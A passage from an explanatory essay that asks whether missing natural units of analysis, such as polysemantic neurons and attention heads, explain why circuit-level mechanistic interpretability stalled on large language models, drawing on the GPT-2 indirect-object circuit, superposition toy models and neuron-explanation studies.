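# Missing natural units of analysis as an explanation for why circuit work stalled in large language models

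## Circuits, their parts, and the claim that the right parts were missing

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by studying the computation inside it. Circuit analysis is one of the field's main methods. A researcher divides the network into parts, works out what each part does, and combines the descriptions into an account of the whole. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that carries out a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

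In 2022, researchers published a detailed circuit for a small language model, GPT-2 small, and hoped to extend the approach to larger models, but this turned out to be hard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor scaling to large models and complex behaviours among the main limits of mechanistic analysis. A different family of methods reached large models sooner. Researchers using these methods start with a concept, such as truthfulness, and look for a single direction inside the network that tracks it.

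One explanation for the difference is that circuit analysis lacked the right parts. Neurons and attention heads are obvious candidates because they are built into a language model's design, but each seems to do several unrelated jobs, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. Methods that start from a concept never needed a full list of parts. The explanation is attractive and fairly popular, but it is less clear whether the experiments support it. Checking that requires defining some terms first.

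### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does the following:

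$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. Applying the formula at each layer in turn shows that the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed, which is a large part of why transformers looked like good subjects for circuit analysis.

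The attention part moves information between token positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, called values, then applies a linear map and adds the result to the residual stream. A head "attends" to a token when the weight on that token is high. A head therefore has two separable halves, which determine where the information comes from and what the head does with it.

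The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream to a larger set of numbers, a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back. These intermediate numbers are the neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the output of a whole layer. The narrower sense is useful because $\sigma$ acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat the individual neuron as a unit of the computation, whereas nothing in the residual stream favours one axis over another.

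Neurons, heads and MLP layers are architectural components, parts that the network's design fixes before training. A part's activation is the value it takes on a given input. This is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head or the residual stream. A vector is a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of coordinates, and it may align with a single neuron or combine hundreds. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most researchers take features to be directions.

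### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept off a model's activations. Suppose a probe at some layer predicts very accurately whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this shows refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since some earlier computation could influence both the activations and the refusal.

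Activation patching gives stronger evidence because it intervenes. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activation of one part with the value that the same part took on another input, lets the rest of the computation run on, and records the change in the output. Mueller and colleagues write the measured quantity, the indirect effect, as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

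where $m$ is some measure of the output, $z$ is the part in question, $z_1$ is its normal value on input $x$, and $z_2$ is the substitute. A large effect shows that the part matters for this behaviour on these inputs. It leaves open whether other parts matter just as much, and whether the result holds on other inputs.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change what the model does, for example to make it refuse more or less often. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions make better parts than neurons do.

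### One finished circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the model's logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Logits are the scores the model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

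To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped in the activation from a parallel sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the clue, and limited the swap's effect to chosen paths through the network. They call this variant path patching. They added a head to the circuit if its swap changed the logit difference a lot, then searched for the heads that feed into it.

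The resulting circuit implements an algorithm that a person could follow. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the final word, "to", other heads pass that record to the heads that copy a name into the prediction. These would otherwise attend to both names, but the record shifts their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary". The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

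| Class of head | Number | What the heads do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the prediction away from the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route |
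| Previous token | 2 | Give the induction heads information about the preceding word |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Earlier work had described induction heads as heads that continue repeated patterns, so if "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, they raise the score of "B". This circuit instead uses their output as a pointer to a position. The earlier description was accurate elsewhere, but it was not enough to identify their role in this task.

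The word "finished" also needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact throughout. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first one, the model could no longer do the task, so their account covers attention but leaves the MLPs' role unexplained. The model was also orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of its day. Researchers still return to this example, though. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because new findings can be compared with the existing circuit.

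### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of work into three steps. The researcher decomposes the network into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the descriptions. If the descriptions fail, the researcher improves either them or the decomposition.

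In the GPT-2 study the first step cost nothing. The architecture comes with a list of 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues took the list as it stood. Most of the labour went into description. For the name movers they computed a copy score: feed a head the vector for a name, and count how often that same name lands among the five tokens it promotes most. All three scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads they separated two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, by patching in activations from sentences that scrambled or reversed one signal and kept the other. The logit difference came out close to

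$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 when the name is random. So position counts for more than twice as much as identity. That is about as precise as a description of a network part gets.

Validation went less well. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit can do the task alone. Wang and colleagues fixed the output of everything outside the circuit (except the MLPs) at an average value, and what was left reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Completeness is a harder test. Write $F(C)$ for the score of the circuit and $F(M)$ for the score of the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then removing any set of heads $K$ should hurt both about equally, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. It stayed small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads.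 But the strictest version of the test, a search for the worst case, found sets where the gap reached 3.09, most of the model's total score of 3.56, so the circuit leaves something out. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

All of this belongs to what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, which "identifies the roles of network components". They contrast it with concept-based interpretability, which "identifies network components for given roles". Reverse engineering works bottom-up, first finding the parts and then working out what they mean. In a concept-based method, which is top-down, the researcher names a concept, collects inputs that differ in it, and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it.

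Researchers who search top-down can find only what they think to look for, which is a good reason to want bottom-up methods. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first hypothesised that it tracks black and white pieces, but later work found that it tracks "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the coding flips with every turn. Sharkey and colleagues add the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

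Top-down methods have the compensating advantage of not requiring an explanation of the rest of the network. If adding one direction makes a model refuse and subtracting it makes the model comply, the experiment has succeeded. As Barez and colleagues point out, the direction need not be the only structure involved in refusal, or capture everything about how the model represents it.

Bottom-up work lacks this freedom because everything in it depends on the first step, dividing the network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues write that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components". Single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, though this remains a hypothesis for large models. Heads are polysemantic too, according to the review. Layers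 are no better as units, since some representations seem to span several of them, while interventions on a single layer look too coarse. Mueller and colleagues agree and call heads "almost always polysemantic". Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because for heads both reviews cite the same 2023 study by Janiak and colleagues. The case against neurons draws on a much longer record of research.

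### What would make a part natural

If architectural components are not natural parts, what would be? The word "natural" bundles several demands together, and it pays to keep them apart:

- A person can describe the part on its own. Someone who reads the description should be able to predict when the part is active, or what it contributes, on text that nobody used in writing the description.
- The part has one role. Barez and colleagues define the failure: a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly, and intervening on it changes behaviour connected with both.
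- The parts are jointly complete. A network reduced to the listed parts should still behave as before, and removing some of them should do the damage that the account predicts.
- The parts interact little. If what one part does depends on the state of dozens of others, the separate descriptions will not add up to an account of the whole.
- The parts are stable. Another dataset, or another training run, should yield the same ones.

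A part can pass one of these tests and fail another. Take the name movers. They do very well on the first: "copies the name it attends to" is a short description, and a copy score above 95% supports it. One would then expect the model to fail without them. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads stepped up. The eight backup heads they singled out are a mixed group. Four closely resemble name movers, while others attend to different names or write in the opposite direction. So the description of a name mover is right about what the head does and a bad guide to what happens in its absence. How much the other heads contribute depends on whether the name movers are working, and that is a failure of the fourth test. (Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, taught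 the model this redundancy. They did not test the idea.)

The whole residual stream at a given layer has the opposite problem. It is complete by construction, since everything that later layers use passes through it, but it carries so many features at once that no useful description of it exists.

Learned parts also have weaknesses. Sparse autoencoders have a stability problem, since the dictionary they learn depends on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them. Even passing the first test can mislead. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically generated descriptions scored well on random structure, and they stress that an interpretable set of features need not be the only one.

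### The argument

The explanation for the stall can now take the form of an argument:

1. Bottom-up analysis needs natural units.
2. Neurons and attention heads are not natural units.
3. This defect does more harm in large models than in small ones.
4. Methods that need no complete set of units advanced on models of the same size.

Conclusion: missing units explain why circuit analysis stalled on large language models.

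The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so all four premises could be true even if something else, such as the effort required, was the main reason circuit work stalled. Premises 1 and 2 supply the mechanism. Premise 3 is meant to explain why a small model yielded a circuit and larger ones did not. Premise 4 is meant to rule out the possibility that large models resist every method.

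The example that made circuits famous is a problem for Premise 1. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads, so if heads are not natural units, bottom-up analysis evidently got quite far without any. A defender can reply that the task was narrow. A head with ten jobs may show only one of them on fifteen sentence templates, so restricting the inputs can make an unnatural unit look natural. This reply seems plausible, and it suggests that a real counterexample would be a validated account of some broad behaviour, across ordinary text, in terms of parts that fail most of the five tests.

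A more philosophical objection to the premise is that a complex system has no single correct division into parts, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the true one, and they choose a level based on what they want to explain. On this view, a unit is natural only for a purpose. Mueller and colleagues make a similar practical point, that heads and layers may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to locate a behaviour. Premise 1 would then hold for some goals and fail for others, so its defender has to say what the stalled work was meant to achieve.

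The strength of premise 2 depends on how strictly "natural" is defined. If a unit must pass all five tests without exception, probably nothing qualifies, and the premise is true but uninteresting. The premise is interesting only under a moderate standard that neurons and heads fail but some other unit could meet. Finding that neurons or heads do as well as the best learned units on the same tests would be evidence against it.

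Some such evidence exists for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on a task where the verb has to agree with its subject in number. A circuit of roughly 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the behaviour, and one of about 200 scored almost perfectly on faithfulness and completeness. These results match those from sparse autoencoders. They depend partly on measuring the neurons before $W_2$ mixes them together. Earlier comparisons used coordinates of the MLP output, after that mixing, where circuits come out about a hundred times larger.

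This is a serious result, but it bears on some of the five tests much more than on others. It shows that a small set of neurons can be nearly complete for a task, but not that each neuron has one role, and the task is again narrow and templated. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 relevant neurons and picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Still, the result means that premise 2 can't be established just by treating it as common knowledge that neurons are hopeless as units of analysis.

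Premise 3 is true only if, as models grow, neurons and heads do worse on the tests or the same failings cause more trouble. Bad units alone are not enough. The GPT-2 study offers one small hint in the premise's favour. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to either name. They did not investigate this further, and one step up in size is too little to show a trend. Arora and colleagues suggest a reason why the trend might run the other way. Several design changes in newer models, such as gated MLPs (which multiply two signals together) and mixtures of experts (which send each token through only a few of many MLPs), may favour sparser activations, which might make individual neurons easier to interpret.

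Compute is a confounder, because the amount needed to find a circuit also grows with model size. An exhaustive search by patching takes one run of the network per part, and a larger model has more parts and needs more compute for each run. Gradient-based approximations to patching can help separate the two explanations, because they need only a handful of runs however many parts there are. If these faster searches over the old units were enough to get circuit work going again, compute was the bottleneck and premise 3 is unnecessary. If they run fine but return circuits that nobody can interpret, that favours the missing-units explanation.

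Top-down methods are the control group for this argument, and premise 4 would fail outright if they had done no better on large models. The more worrying possibility is that they did better at something easier. A working steering vector shows that a certain change to the activations alters a certain behaviour under the tested conditions, and Joshi and colleagues note that even this can fail for a direction that a probe reads with high accuracy. A circuit is supposed to explain how the behaviour comes about. A fair comparison would keep the goal fixed and vary only the units. Arora and colleagues come close to running half of that comparison. On fifty questions about state capitals, they found a single neuron that they could turn up or down to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases. It therefore seems feasible to control one behaviour with ordinary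 neurons in a model of eight billion parameters. If that is typical, top-down methods succeeded more because their goal was easier than because they did not depend on units.

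## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Premise 2 is easiest to illustrate with neurons from image classifiers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Dreyer and colleagues of neurons near the output of one such classifier, ResNet50. One neuron responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

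Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"), and a huge variety of other phrases. When they ran the model over ten billion tokens of text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

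### An observation and its possible causes

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things, and superposition is one hypothesis about the cause. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often use the two words interchangeably.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines superposition exactly for features that are directions. If each column of a matrix $W$ is the direction of one feature, the features are in superposition when $W^\top W$ is not invertible. This is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. This kind of superposition therefore leads to polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without it.

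Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, with values $x$ and $y$. If one neuron computes $x+y$ and the other computes $x-y$, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. This arrangement might be useful for computing the product of the two values. Since $xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, a layer can approximate the product from neurons that respond to the sum and neurons that respond to the difference.

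This sort of polysemanticity is fairly harmless, because a change of basis undoes it. Half the sum of the two neurons' activations is $x$, and half their difference is $y$. With superposition, no change of basis can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply a representation like the residual stream by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that read from it, the model computes exactly the same thing. There is therefore no reason to expect features to line up with the individual dimensions of such a representation. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function prevents the change from being undone this way, which gives training some incentive to align features with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues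 in which polysemantic neurons arise from noise, or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even when the model has enough dimensions for its features.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition sounds like a bad deal for the network, since overlapping features get mixed up. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when it is worth it. The model squeezes a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore the list:

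$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. The model reads the feature back by taking the dot product of that direction with $h$.

Take three equally important features, two neurons, and $b = 0$. The best way to fit all three in is to space their directions 120 degrees apart:

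$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

"Neuron" is a slightly loose term here, because these two numbers can go negative and the ReLU acts only when the model recovers the features from them. The overlap between any two directions is their dot product, $\cos 120° = -\tfrac12$. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3, while the second goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3.

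| Active features (value 1 each) | Values of the two neurons | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | $(1,\, 0)$ | $1,\, -\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac12$ | $1,\, 0,\, 0$ |
| 1 and 2 | $(\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12,\, \tfrac12,\, -1$ | $\tfrac12,\, \tfrac12,\, 0$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0,\, 0)$ | $0,\, 0,\, 0$ | $0,\, 0,\, 0$ |

When one feature is active, the other two get false readings of $-\tfrac12$, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the model restores the list perfectly. When two are active, each subtracts half from the other, so both come out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out completely.

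The model makes an error when two or more of the three features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, exactly two are active with probability $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99$, or about 0.03%, and all three with probability one in a million. The model therefore makes an error on roughly one input in 3,400.

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and drop the third. The model's best guess for the missing feature is then always its average value. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the expected squared error of this layout is $p(1-p)$. For the triangle it is $\tfrac12 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3$, which simplifies to $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. When $p$ is 1%, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the other layout's is 0.0099, about 65 times larger. Training reduces average error, so it favors the triangle here despite occasional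 collisions. The two layouts have equal error at $p = \tfrac13$, and dropping a feature is better when features are more common than that.

The trained toy models behave the same way, although their features take values between 0 and 1 and the models learn their own layouts. Elhage and colleagues gave a model five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, and a ReLU alone does not remove the resulting interference, so the model also learned slightly negative offsets to remove it.

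A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That leaves room for far more features than neurons, with much smaller overlaps than in the triangle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent features, or ones where errors are dangerous, may still need cleaner directions. How much of this applies to real networks is an open question, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from the toy models.

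### Why one weight is not one connection

When neurons respond to several unrelated features, the weights between them can be very hard to interpret, even if this barely hurts the network's performance. Suppose neuron P feeds neuron Q in the next layer, and each carries five features. The weight between them then contributes to $5 \times 5 = 25$ connections between features. It might be large and positive because one of P's features should activate one of Q's. The other 24 connections may be side effects that weights elsewhere in the layer cancel out.

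In symbols, let the first layer store feature $i$ in direction $d_i$, let $W$ now stand for the matrix of weights between the layers, and let the next layer read feature $j$ in direction $e_j$. The strength of the connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

$$C_{ji} = e_j^\top W d_i = \sum_{q}\sum_{p} e_{jq}\, W_{qp}\, d_{ip}$$

where $p$ runs over neurons in the first layer and $q$ over neurons in the second. The weight $W_{qp}$ appears in this sum for every pair of features that involves both neurons, which is where the 25 comes from. Each connection also adds up contributions from many weights.

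The triangle shows how misleading a single weight can be. Suppose the next layer copies both neurons, so that $W$ is the identity matrix, and reads features in the same three directions. The weight from the first neuron to its copy is $+1$. Features 2 and 3 both have $-\tfrac12$ in that neuron, so this weight contributes $(-\tfrac12)(1)(-\tfrac12) = +\tfrac14$ to the connection between them. The second neuron contributes $-\tfrac34$, so the total is $-\tfrac12$ and feature 2 suppresses feature 3. Someone who looked only at the first neuron's weight would think that feature 2 promotes feature 3.

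A researcher with access to the model knows every entry of $W$ but not the directions $d_i$ and $e_j$. Without them there is nothing to multiply $W$ by on either side, and different guesses about them give different circuits for the same weights. This is the best argument for premise 1, that you need to know the features before you can read the connections between them.

Even when the directions are known, the formula applies only to a linear part of the network. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out that an interpretable feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A connection through an MLP layer therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

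Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by studying a narrow set of inputs, where only one of P's features and one of Q's may occur, so that the weight connects a single pair. They can also settle for a circuit of raw neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, but they still have to explain what each neuron does in it.

A third option is to split the neuron. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) assume that different concepts reach a polysemantic neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. For each input that strongly activates the neuron, they multiply every incoming weight by the activation it carries, which gives the exact contribution of each earlier neuron. They group inputs with similar contributions and divide the neuron into subunits, one per group, whose weights add up to the original ones. In DINOv2, a vision model, the subunits respond to more coherent sets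 of images than the whole neuron does, and the network's output does not change. So at least some of the concepts that share a neuron can be separated by where their input comes from.

### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

This matters only if polysemantic neurons are common enough in real models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 was given text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

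OpenAI reported that, in its own study, just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) got an explanation that scored 0.8 or higher. A score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. OpenAI said the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. The method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

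The other 99.7% are not necessarily polysemantic. Some may have scored low because their explanations were poor, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when it could revise them against counterexamples. OpenAI also notes that a neuron might score low because it represents a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. Even a high score concerns only the text that activates a neuron, so it can't distinguish between two neurons that both respond to full stops, one to predict a capital letter and the other to count sentences.

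### Sparse probes across model sizes

Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a feature and looking for neurons that track it. They trained probes that could use at most $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 256 down to 1. If a probe with $k = 1$ does well, a single neuron is enough to identify the feature. They tested over 100 features in ten categories, such as parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

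Gurnee and colleagues' most direct evidence of superposition comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. In the early layers they found many neurons that seemed to pick out one compound almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, each of these neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Those phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so when they added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security", the sum separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Short phrases suit superposition well because there are a great many of them and only one can end at any given token.

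A feature that needs several neurons is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with three neurons, each responding to only one of the three properties. A probe with $k = 1$ would do badly and one with $k = 3$ would do well, just as with superposition.

The effect of model size gives premise 3 little support. On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while those for parts of speech and compound words stayed about the same. Some of the simplest text features were most concentrated in the smallest models, possibly because larger models split features up. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants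 in Python code and shouting on the internet.

If neurons became steadily worse units as models grew, we would expect the average to move the other way. OpenAI's falling explanation scores do suggest that neurons get worse, but those scores also depend on the quality of the explainer. The trend in the average might not continue in larger models, since 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards.

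### Measurements on newer models

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted concepts per neuron in three more recent models. They had GPT-4o write explanations of a neuron, split these into single conditions, and used a clustering algorithm to group conditions with similar wording. Each group counted as one concept.

| Model | Mean concepts per neuron, by layer | Mean score of the refined explanations, by layer |
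|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The counts imply about 25 pairs of concepts between two typical Llama neurons, as in the example above, but they may be too high. Liu and colleagues examined the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, which is not a random sample and may favour neurons with many roles. The method also has GPT-4o keep every plausible cue at the first stage, which raises the count. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, does not return a single cluster under its usual settings, so averages just above two may be close to the lowest possible result.

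More importantly, the concepts are often related. One Llama neuron received six explanations, including the "#" that opens a comment in Python, the plus sign that marks an added line in version control, and unfinished code. A person might say this neuron responds to programming notation. The counts show that a single short description misses a lot, but they don't show that neurons do unrelated things. They also don't establish a trend with model size, because the three models come from different families and the 4-billion-parameter model scores about the same as the 2-billion-parameter one.

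Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, raise a different problem with such measurements. If a neuron responds to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside, standard metrics count two unrelated concepts, but the neuron may just be responding to the word. To check, they used 407 ambiguous words and compared MLP activations between sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and between sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the sentences shared the word. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

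Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 shared a word. This figure counts pairs of inputs, so it doesn't measure how many neurons shared words could explain. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the polysemanticity scores, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons. They describe the correction as conservative, so the true share may be higher, but a shared word can't explain why one neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

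### Neurons with one clear role

Some neurons do seem to respond to only one thing. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that these neurons would represent the general context of a passage, because such features are useful on almost every token and interference would be harmful. They found neurons that are active on French text and almost nowhere else. Another neuron responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

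These neurons also affect what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model, prediction loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while loss on other text barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably spreads the work across more of them. A neuron in a large model can therefore have one clear role and still explain very little of the behaviour, which is a separate problem from polysemanticity.

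It is hard to be sure that a neuron has only one role. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, which could count as an exception or as part of the same concept. Researchers disagree about what "monosemantic" should mean. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that random samples of text never include it.

The available estimates of how common clear neurons are come from indirect measures. OpenAI's 0.3% counts neurons that GPT-4 could explain well in 2023, which probably misses some. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that neurons which reappear in separately trained models are more likely to be interpretable. It compares five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. The models started from different random values, and 1–5% of neurons have a counterpart in the others. This is a rough guide at best, because a neuron with several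 roles could recur and a neuron with one role might not. Both figures suggest that clear neurons are a small minority, but they come from GPT-2 models and may not hold for newer designs.

The share also depends on how developers train the model. OpenAI got better explanation scores from models with different activation functions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they found in these models often contained neurons that match natural concepts, with simple connections between them. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, although larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability.

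## Attention heads with more than one role

Attention heads matter more than neurons to the argument about the stall, because Wang and colleagues built their GPT-2 small circuit entirely from heads. A head's design also lets it do several jobs more easily than a neuron can.

### What a head computes

Leaving out bias terms, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

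Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is a key, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns query-key matches into the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies, or what it turns the copied information into. If a head attends only to "Monday", it writes $W_{OV}$ times the residual stream at that position, and in some heads the result promotes "Tuesday".

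This formula explains much of the appeal of heads as units. Each head has its own weights and its own softmax, and the heads' outputs are added together. A researcher can therefore remove one head while the others in its layer run as before. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as important for causal experiments. The attention weights are also easy to inspect because they form a map from tokens to tokens. Finally, there are few heads to check. GPT-2 small has 144, compared with about 37,000 MLP neurons.

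The formula also shows why a head might have several jobs. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. A head in GPT-2 small carries 64 numbers from each position it reads, so $W_{OV}$ can pick up as many as 64 independent directions and map each to a different output. This gives the head enough dimensions to do several unrelated jobs without superposition.

### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

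Attention heads can fail as units of analysis in two ways. One head may do several unrelated jobs, in which case a researcher could in principle split it. Or several heads may share a job that none of them does alone, so the researcher has to combine pieces of different heads.

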